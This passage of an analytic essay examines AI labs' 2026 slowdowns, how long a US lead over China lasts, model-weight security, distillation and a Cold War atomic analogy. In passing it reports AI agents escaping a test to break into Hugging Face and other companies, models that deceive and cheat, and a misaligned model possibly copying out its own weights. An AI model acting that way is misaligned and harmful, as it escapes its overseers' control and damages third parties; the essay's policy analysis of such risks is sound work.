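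In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler pointed out that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down or hold their positions.

Incidents did not always lead to long slowdowns. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. The company then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals.

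### The calls to slow down

Staff at AI companies had already called for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) also asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

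Amodei thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so there is far more to study. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Karnofsky and Greenblatt also want most of the extra time to come late in development, though Amodei did not propose that companies stop training.

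His plan had three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. Amodei made the supporters' case for security. He wanted the slowdown to preserve America's lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he therefore supported tighter chip controls, measures against distillation and stronger protection against model theft.

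OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to let evaluators in too. He had already told staff that he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though getting them to agree might be hard. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

President Trump refused, and Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which is the view that critics of lab security worry about. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that Trump later said America was "not going to be putting on brakes", although the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI. China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The second step of Amodei's plan needed government support, so after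 Trump's refusal the companies could do little more than make voluntary promises.

### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work was not far enough along by January. In June, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, but it put no such condition on this delay.

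Much of the extra time went into security. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the new model's weights from theft. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company was training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to security, monitoring and other safety work, and more than 100 other employees were also moving.

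So Anthropic gave up part of its lead to protect the rest. Six weeks a year is a slowdown of about 11.5%, close to the 10% that Aschenbrenner thought worth accepting for strong security. But smaller research projects continued during those weeks, and the company can use their results when the big training run begins.

Lifland (2026), who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, estimated how much difference this would make in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The median estimate from the project's model is that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

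Anthropic also began a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The next table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the effect.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
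|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for all companies | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain and generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If the estimates are roughly right, the short wait matters more than the widely reported six-week delay, because it interrupts the use of AI to build better AI.

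Anthropic was also speeding up. METR estimated from internal data and staff interviews that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks and still make about 77% more progress in a year than it would have at the earlier pace. The estimate is close to one of the tests for a highly capable model in Anthropic's policy, but that test compares the pace with what it would be without much help from AI, and Anthropic was already using AI a year earlier.

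Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone will decide when the work is good enough. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk. Anthropic began selling new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. However, it later held back the general release of further frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

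Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, which gives no sign that investors thought the six-week delay would cost the company much. The rise doesn't show that they approved of the delay, though, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

Evaluators inside the company could settle some of these doubts. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full access the two companies promised, partly because both have intellectual property to hide. The secrecy that protects a company's lead therefore makes it harder to check whether the company is using that lead as it claims.

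OpenAI published its own proposals the same day. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Before crossing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough, beginning with their ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), Altman and Brockman said the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that such decisions are hard when a company doesn't know whether its rivals have comparable standards.

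### Whether the lead made the difference

OpenAI's broadest stop came when Anthropic was about level with it, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with no gap over a hostile rival takes no precautions. Meta was behind its competitors when it delayed a model. Anthropic, which was months ahead of Chinese labs, roughly doubled its pace in the year before it postponed one training run. Based on these cases, a lead may be neither necessary nor sufficient for caution.

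But the pauses were short compared with the leads. Amodei, quoted by WPXI, estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The table shows what share of a lead each delay would have used up if the company had stopped all capability work, though no company did.

| Delay | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months |
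|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two weeks | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Anthropic, from November: six weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| Mythos, February to June: four months | More than all of it | 67% | 33% |

Any of these companies could stop for two weeks without letting China overtake, but nobody knows whether they would have stopped if a Chinese lab had been two weeks behind. Anthropic held Mythos back for longer than any of the fixed-length delays, and Amodei says the company was several months ahead at the time. This fits the view that a longer lead allows a longer delay, though it is a single case that relies on the company's word.

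The stops that followed incidents are also weak evidence about what a leading developer would freely choose. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers may have to stop them to avoid lawsuits and further damage, whether it is ahead or behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were also all dealing with similar failures that summer, and a company loses less ground by stopping if its competitors slow down too.

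Fudenberg and Koh's model may explain these stops better than a formula based on the size of the lead. In the model, enough danger can keep companies to a safe pace even when none is ahead. The incidents probably made the danger seem greater to the people running the labs. If so, a frightening test result might slow a leader more than another three months of lead would.

Security could still matter, because a leading developer that becomes frightened needs time to act. No company is known to have stopped all its capability work in 2026 for even two months, the shortest lead in Greenblatt's Plan C, so the year's events do not test that plan. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too short, and that it would take many years to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would have America resume only if that failed,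 and then as slowly as it could without losing to China. That fallback would depend on protecting America's lead.

### What it costs to get ahead

A developer that pauses once it is ahead has usually raced to take the lead. Amodei accepts that this is a problem. He wants a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. Anthropic has more influence on other companies when it leads, but he concedes that its being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the company's record justifies the strategy, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead.

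thezvi considers this a bad bargain. By racing toward superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to race too, and he thinks the safety practices it offers in return are nowhere near good enough. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei accepts, though Amodei thinks it works less well.

Which of them is right depends partly on how much competition from Anthropic has sped up its rivals, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the most dangerous systems by two to four weeks. If Anthropic's push to the front has sped up other companies by more than that, its restraint has not yet made up for the lost time.

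## How much of a lead security can protect, and by when

A developer can slow down without being overtaken only for as long as its lead lasts. Theft can erase that lead, but rivals also catch up by buying chips, hiring researchers, copying ideas and training on the leader's outputs, and lab security does little to stop most of these. The security also has to be in place before the lab builds a model that a state would make every effort to steal.

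### Where a lead comes from

A lab gets ahead because it has more chips, better algorithms, better data or better researchers. The weights are the product of all four.

| Source of the lead | How a follower can get it without breaking in | What lab security can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licensed sales, smuggling, renting computing power abroad | Nothing |
| Algorithms | Papers, former employees, independent discovery | Stop break-ins and limit what staff can take with them |
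| Data | Distillation, or buying from the same suppliers | Stop theft of the files |
| Researchers | Hiring or training them | Very little |
| Weights | No other way, though distillation copies some of their abilities | Stop or delay theft |

According to IFP, America produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about ten times as much to use. Even an AI lab with perfect security could not have kept chips from Chinese companies, because America has approved the sale of some powerful ones to China, smugglers bring in others, and the companies rent still more through cloud services. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on some of Nvidia's best chips in Thailand. Anthropic notes that prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

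Algorithms can spread even when a lab keeps them secret, because selling a product that uses them shows competitors that the approach works. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but competitors could see where to put their effort, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

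Arbel and Tokson contrast AI with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. AI researchers can take much of what they know to a new employer. Kokotajlo's team guessed that nearly half of all algorithmic progress would leak as long as researchers could go home at night.

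Distillation bypasses lab security because the distiller is a customer. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 requests per account, which a busy customer might send. In November a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms were helping to supply the data that Chinese companies train on.

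### What closing each leak would add

IFP has put rough figures on how much longer America's lead could be.

| Policy | Effect on America's lead |
|---|---|
| None: America keeps about ten times China's computing power | About 8 months |
| Stop distillation | Adds about 7 months |
| Tighten chip controls until the advantage is well over 100 times | Adds several months |
| Protect weights from theft | Adds nothing by itself, but stops a thief from quickly erasing the lead |

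In the best case, IFP thinks these policies could give America a lead of more than two years. The estimate for distillation comes from the American AI industry, which wants the government to act against distillation. But it fits Alexander's estimate that ten times the computing power gives a lead of one to two years. If distillation now shortens America's lead by seven months, the same advantage in chips would otherwise give it a lead of about 15 months.

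Anthropic's claim that America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months also depends on chip controls and action against distillation, and it assumes that nobody steals the best model.

A larger supply of chips gives the leader only a limited head start, because training the same model takes less computing power over time. IFP says that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could train the same model a year later. At RAND's slower estimate, in which the computing power needed halves every eight months, the follower would have to wait about 27 months. These delays apply if the follower learns about better methods as soon as the leader does, so guarding algorithmic secrets could lengthen them.

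### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index of capability, has compared Chinese models with American ones and open-weight models with closed ones. Its researcher Barry looked at hacking alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured hacking skills, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in several fields. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, that separates tests with published questions from those with secret ones.

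| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models, hacking only | AISI | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3, hacking only | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
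| DeepSeek V4 Pro, several fields | CAISI | About 8 months |
| Chinese models, public tests | Ihle | 4 to 6 months |
| Chinese models, private tests | Ihle | 8 to 10 months |

Most of these estimates fall between four and ten months. Ihle's results suggest that the shorter ones understate the lead, because Chinese labs may be training their models, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on publicly available questions.

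It is less clear whether the gap is growing. CAISI thought it was, while The Decoder pointed out that Artificial Analysis's independent index showed it holding steady. AISI's figures show it shrinking, but only for hacking.

The apparent size of the American lead depends heavily on the test, as Kimi K3 shows. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at coding the visible parts of websites. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results on 41 tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. The leading American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Thezvi's *On Kimi K3* judged the model as a whole to be at least four months behind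 and most likely six.

thezvi also wrote that "the months are denser now", meaning that each month of lag represents more progress than it used to. Epoch AI offers some support for this. The average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models amounts to eight points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. A lead that looks short on the calendar can therefore be worth a lot, and so can a theft.

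All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, so for part of that time its real lead was longer than any public measurement showed. Chinese labs may also have unreleased models, and Anthropic says these labs increasingly withhold their best ones.

In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could lengthen Chinese models' lag to as much as nine months. That would be two months more than Epoch AI's average, but still far less than the lead underlying tlevin's 17-month figure.

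### How secure the labs are

Companies don't publish their position on RAND's scale, so outsiders have to guess. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4, while others were much further behind.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, published around the same time in 2025, was more pessimistic, calling every American frontier lab "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). A lab can have a spy on its staff and still keep its weights, so this claim is consistent with there being no confirmed theft. More than a year later, IFP still thought that well-funded, state-backed groups could steal the weights and that the companies could not stop them.

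The known failures did not require a state's best hackers. Thiergart mentioned a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. *A week of new models* reports that a small private group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. One member reportedly used a contractor's login to reach a supplier's systems, and leaked information about Anthropic's infrastructure helped the group find the model. The group could use Mythos, but there is no report that they copied its weights.

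Anthropic has since isolated some of its computers and fixed thousands of vulnerabilities, but a company may hesitate to go much further. An Anthropic researcher once wrote that the first AI systems able to transform research would need protection from all but the most sophisticated state attacks, which is roughly SL4. The researcher thought the company couldn't add much more security than that without seriously disrupting its work. Greenblatt replied that a model able to make AI research more than five times as productive would need SL5, and probably something stronger within a year.

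Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. When she spoke in 2025, the task force wanted American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years, or around May 2028. OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028, so if both kept to schedule, the model would be ready about two months before the security it needed.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. IFP cites RAND's estimate that a secure data centre for running finished models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a trial and $277 million to $345 million at full scale. A secure site for training models would cost more, but $345 million is only about 1.4% of the $25 billion that Alexander expected GPT-6's training to cost.

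Personnel security is harder. Thiergart said that many of the labs' technical staff are not American citizens, that government security clearances take too long, and that few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. Strictly separating projects, as intelligence agencies do, would also slow research too much. She wasn't sure that a lab at SL5 could serve customers at all.

IFP suggests that the government build a small SL4 or SL5 site so that a company could move a dangerous model there in an emergency. That would protect the weights sooner than rebuilding every lab would, but it wouldn't protect the methods, which people working elsewhere would still know.

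### Hackers with AI

AI systems that are good at hacking could make all these estimates too optimistic. In another test, AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. A real lab would be a much harder target, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

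The House committees reported that by September an open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The committees concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in hacking, though five months is close to Barry's six or seven.

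A leading lab can use its own model for defence first. IFP thinks AI may eventually favour defenders in cybersecurity, because developers can find and repair flaws before attackers have tools as good. By Barry's figures, a lab would have about half a year to search its own systems for flaws with a better model than anyone could download.

But searching well may not be enough. Suppose a lab's systems have 100 serious flaws, and its AI has a 99% chance of finding each one. The AI still has a 63% chance of missing at least one. An attacker with a weaker model might miss it too, but one with an equally good model has a better chance of finding it. A lab's lead therefore helps protect its secrets, and if its model were stolen, the lab would also lose part of that protection.

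Fixing software also doesn't stop a bribed employee or someone with a contractor's stolen login. Thiergart would treat AI systems as possible insiders too, since a misaligned model might try to copy its own weights out. She said this before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, and that incident makes the risk easier to imagine.

### Locking the lab after the theft

In a comment replying to habryka, Greenblatt described a scenario in which the American government secures a lab only after China has stolen a model that speeds up research tenfold.

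A simple calculation illustrates how much of America's lead would survive if a lab became completely secure the day after its model was stolen. It assumes that China is seven months behind before the theft. It also assumes that the model triples America's overall pace, in line with AI Lab Watch's guess about the effect of a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, but only doubles China's because China has fewer chips. The table gives the time China would need to match what America has at each point.

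| Months after the theft | America's lead after the theft | America's lead if there had been no theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | 7 months |
| 6 | 3 months | 10 months |
| 12 | 6 months | 13 months |

Securing the labs after the theft lets America build a new lead, but only by going at full speed, and America never recovers the seven-month lead it lost. Any pause after the theft would put it behind. Without the theft, it could have paused for up to seven months as soon as it had the model, which is when Greenblatt thinks a pause would be most useful.

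habryka's reply was that states will probably be able to steal the weights whatever anyone does, in which case the right-hand column is out of reach. Greenblatt has said what he means by state-proof security: one of China's three highest-priority hacking operations of the year would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. That works out at a risk of less than 1% a month. Someone with experience in formal computer security told him that no measures could achieve this for a file in regular use, and that no company would accept the isolation it required.

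Greenblatt and habryka may be thinking of different kinds of model. habryka's doubts were mostly about systems that need the internet or that thousands of people can reach, which includes any model a company sells. Greenblatt noted that cutting a system off from all outside networks is simple in principle, but the company then can't offer the model to the public. A lab could do this for a model it used only for research. It would lose the sales, but Greenblatt expected companies to sell much less at that stage anyway.

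Once a lab without good security has a model worth protecting, it is more likely to stop briefly, install part of the protection and carry on than to stop until it has SL5. Some people expect such a lab to stop until its security is good, and Anthropic's recent delay is some evidence for this, because it put off a training run partly to protect the new model's weights. But the delay was for about six weeks, and SL5 would probably take far longer. Thiergart called it a massive effort that needed to happen within one to two years, and said that deadline would be hard to meet. A lab with a lead of seven or eight months could easily fall behind if it stopped until it had SL5.

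The pause would also have to come before the theft, when the lab's managers would have no proof that anyone was about to steal the model.

### When slowing down costs little

Weak security could also mean that a leader loses less of its lead by slowing down. A draft roadmap that Greenblatt co-wrote for *AI 2040* considers a follower that gets most of its progress from the leader's leaks. If the leader slows down, there is less to leak, so the follower slows down too. The roadmap suggests that American companies might then go only as fast as China would by itself, which would leave as much time as possible to prepare for more powerful AI.

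Gan's model can be used to estimate how this would affect the lead. He estimated that a follower six months behind gets about 80% of its progress from the leader, so on its own it would advance at a fifth of the leader's full speed. The next table compares a year with the leader at full speed to a year with the leader at half speed. It measures the lead as the number of months the leader would need to cover the gap at full speed.

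| Follower | Lead after a year at full speed | Lead after a year at half speed | Cost of slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on leaks, which continue | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Relies on leaks, until security stops them all | 15.6 | 9.6 | 6 |
| Never needed leaks | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If the leaks continue, slowing down shrinks the leader's lead by half as much as it would against a follower that didn't need the leaks. The leader could go at half speed indefinitely, and its lead would shrink somewhat but settle at a little over two months. It would then have twice as long to prepare for each new level of capability, and the follower would never overtake it.

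A leader that slows down gives up twice as much lead with security as it would with leaks, but it ends the year with a lead three times as large. A leader determined to slow down is therefore better off with security. But security also gives a leader that is tempted to race more reason to do so, because a year at full speed adds 9.6 months to its lead with perfect security and nothing with leaks.

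The roadmap's argument holds only if the follower depends heavily on leaks, and the evidence on that is mixed. The House committees' findings and the short time between o1 and DeepSeek's competing model both support the claim that it does. Kokotajlo also believes this. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because slowing America would slow China too.

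If ending distillation would add seven months to an eight-month lead, as IFP estimates, China would fall to 15 months behind and then presumably keep pace with the leader. Gan's follower, by contrast, would drop to a fifth of the leader's speed without leaks. A follower that could keep pace from further back would soon overtake a leader that slowed to half speed. But papers and former employees would still help China after distillation ended, so IFP's estimate doesn't show how fast China could go entirely on its own.

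Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for months, yet Zhipu matched its hacking skills by September. This is imperfect evidence that withholding a model doesn't stop a follower for long, because Zhipu had about three months in which it could have learned from Fable 5, a similar model that Anthropic released in June.

American AI companies would also have to slow down together. They are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic stopped alone, a Chinese lab could distil OpenAI's or Google's models instead and lose very little. So far the companies have not agreed on a common pace.

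China might also do more of its own research if the leaks stopped, as East Germany did in Glitz and Meyersson's simulation of the country without spies.

In the roadmap's scenario, the follower gets most of its progress from leaks only because its own research is slow. If a model that could do the research itself leaked, a follower with the chips to run it could keep advancing even if the leader stopped. Weak security might therefore let the leader slow down for a few years without losing much of its lead, but the leader would still have to secure its weights before it built such a model.

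## Whether a leader that cannot be robbed still negotiates

A leader whose models nobody can steal could also use its lead to bargain. Anthropic argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It says a lead gives America more influence over how China handles AI, and that democracies need one to get favourable terms from authoritarian governments. The opposite view is that a leader whose position is not under threat has little reason to offer anything, and that a follower is likely to speed up if it expects to lose permanently.

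### What a lead does to a bargain

Suppose America and China can either race to build superintelligence or make a deal to develop it safely, and the benefits are worth 100. A race has a 30% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise, one country wins and takes everything. If America would win 90% of the races that don't end in disaster, racing is worth 63 to America and 7 to China. Both would prefer any deal that gave America more than 63 and China more than 7, which leaves 30 to bargain over.

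| America's chance of winning | Risk of disaster | America needs at least | China needs at least | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| 90% | 30% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| 50% | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 5 |
| 90% | 5% | 85.5 | 9.5 | 5 |

America's lead affects which side gets the better terms, but how much there is to bargain over depends only on how dangerous a race would be. So Anthropic could be right that a lead would win America favourable terms, even if it makes a deal no more likely. A leader that used its lead to make a race safer would also have less reason to make a deal.

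A deal can still fail if both countries are too confident. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5%, America thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, and China puts its own chance at 40%. America then wants at least 85.5 out of 100 and China at least 38, which together exceed 100. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks something like this is happening. He said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on AI. A larger lead might end that belief, but only if China can see it.

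The calculation also assumes that both countries keep their promises. A leading country could accept a deal today and break it once it was too far ahead for others to stop. A larger American lead would therefore give China more reason to doubt America's word.

### The American atomic monopoly

*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, suggests that the closest historical parallel to AI may be the first years of the Cold War. America tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and led without a rival until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

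America did negotiate. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would send inspectors everywhere. Once these controls were working, America would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share what it knew. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

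This was a bigger offer than we would expect from a leader with nothing to fear. But America would have given up its bombs only after the Soviet Union had admitted inspectors and handed over control of its uranium, and even then only the Americans would have had experience of building a bomb. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls. America refused to disarm without a way to check that other countries were keeping their promise.

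In July, during the talks, America tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

Perhaps no offer would have worked. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any plan that stopped it. The programme fits the view that a follower speeds up when it faces a dominant rival.

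### What the spies changed

The American monopoly was less secure than it looked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. A US congressional committee concluded in 1951 that it had saved at least 18 months. Some historians give a lower figure, because a shortage of uranium delayed the Soviet programme more than the lack of a design did.

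By Holloway's estimate, the American nuclear monopoly would have lasted five or six years without Soviet spies, so they shortened it by between a fifth and a third. Klaus Fuchs, one of those spies, could not supply uranium or reactors. Similarly, a thief who steals model weights still needs chips.

Better security would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The talks had effectively failed by the end of 1946, and America kept its nuclear monopoly for another 32 months without reaching an agreement. American officials also thought they had longer than they did, so they were negotiating much as a leader with a safe lead would. As late as the summer of 1949, the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

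The spies also gave Stalin a good view of the American programme, which habryka would expect to make a race less likely. It didn't slow Stalin down. But habryka's example was two rivals who discover they are evenly matched, whereas Fuchs showed Stalin a weapon he didn't have.

### Agreements between vulnerable rivals

The first treaty to limit nuclear weapons, apart from a 1959 treaty that kept weapons out of Antarctica, came in 1963, 14 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. It banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The United States and the Soviet Union also set up a hotline between their capitals that year. In 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, the two countries agreed to limit missile launchers. They also limited defences against missiles, which deliberately left both countries open to attack.

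So the important agreements came only after both sides were vulnerable. But vulnerability was not enough, since each could have done the other terrible damage for much of the 1950s. Nor did the two sides need equal arsenals, since America had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed the test ban in 1963. The treaty also came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments. People could therefore cite it as evidence whether they think leads, vulnerability or frightening incidents produce agreements.

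The comparison with AI fails in several places. An AI lead usually lasts only months, and the follower can learn from the leader's products. Inspectors can find uranium mines and reactors more easily than improvements in code. In mid-1946 America had only about nine bombs, too few to be sure of dominating the world, whereas a superintelligence might quickly give its owner a permanent advantage.

The biggest difference is that America in 1946 had no reason to fear that its bombs would act on their own. A company or country that builds a misaligned AI could be the AI's first victim. Even a leader that nobody can rob or overtake therefore has a reason to want more time. Whether it needs a rival's cooperation to get that time depends on how long its lead is.

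### Whether uncertainty is the real danger

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about what makes a race dangerous. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the collection of papers with RAND.

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when no government knows how capable its rivals' AI is or what they plan to do with it. She starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis developed. A country that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbours, who can't tell whether it means to attack. They arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. Kreps blames this kind of uncertainty for the repeated crises between America and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, and expects AI to create more of it.

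She concludes that faster development could be safer, provided that rivals can watch it. She wants governments to see test results, the amount of computing power in use, and other signs of progress. She also hopes that AGI would help by simulating how a crisis might unfold, so that rivals had similar expectations about what a move would lead to. She admits that a country that opened up while its rival stayed secretive would be at a disadvantage, so she suggests small steps that each side can check.

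Companies could do most of this without making their weights less secure, since Kreps doesn't ask them to publish their models or training data. But if their security also hid how capable their models were, it would prolong the uncertainty she worries about.

Her historical example also has a less comforting reading. After learning how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, the American government made this public in 1961. The Cuban missile crisis came a year later, and many historians think Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up for that weakness. Ending the uncertainty may have made the Soviet Union more reckless, as Stafford and colleagues' model predicts for a follower with little to lose.

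In the same collection, Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners. His timeline is also much shorter than Kreps's. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so going twice as fast would remove 7 to 15 years of ambiguity. Brundage expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period is nearly over, and speeding up would provide very little of the clarity Kreps wants.

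### Whether the follower's defeat would be permanent

A follower has most reason to panic if second place means losing everything. James Fearon doubts that it does, at least for a country with nuclear weapons. He argues that AGI won't let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack properly in advance, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons around or find other ways to deliver them. Even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade China.

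If Fearon is right, both halves of the argument against a safe lead are weaker. China has less reason to race desperately, and America still has a reason to negotiate because it always has something to fear from China.

An example from Pruet and colleagues points the other way. If by 2030 AI made research on detecting submarines go ten times faster, there would be a century's worth of progress by 2040, and the submarines that countries rely on to survive a first strike might no longer be safe. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but Karl Mueller points out in his paper for the RAND collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A Chinese government that expected such a breakthrough might attack an American AI project even if Fearon turned out to be right.

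Mueller describes three ways to avoid such an attack: defend the project so well that an attack looks futile, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something that makes peace more attractive, such as openness or shared technology. Lab security is an example of the first. A leader that relies only on defense does not reassure a frightened rival, so it may need to offer something as well.

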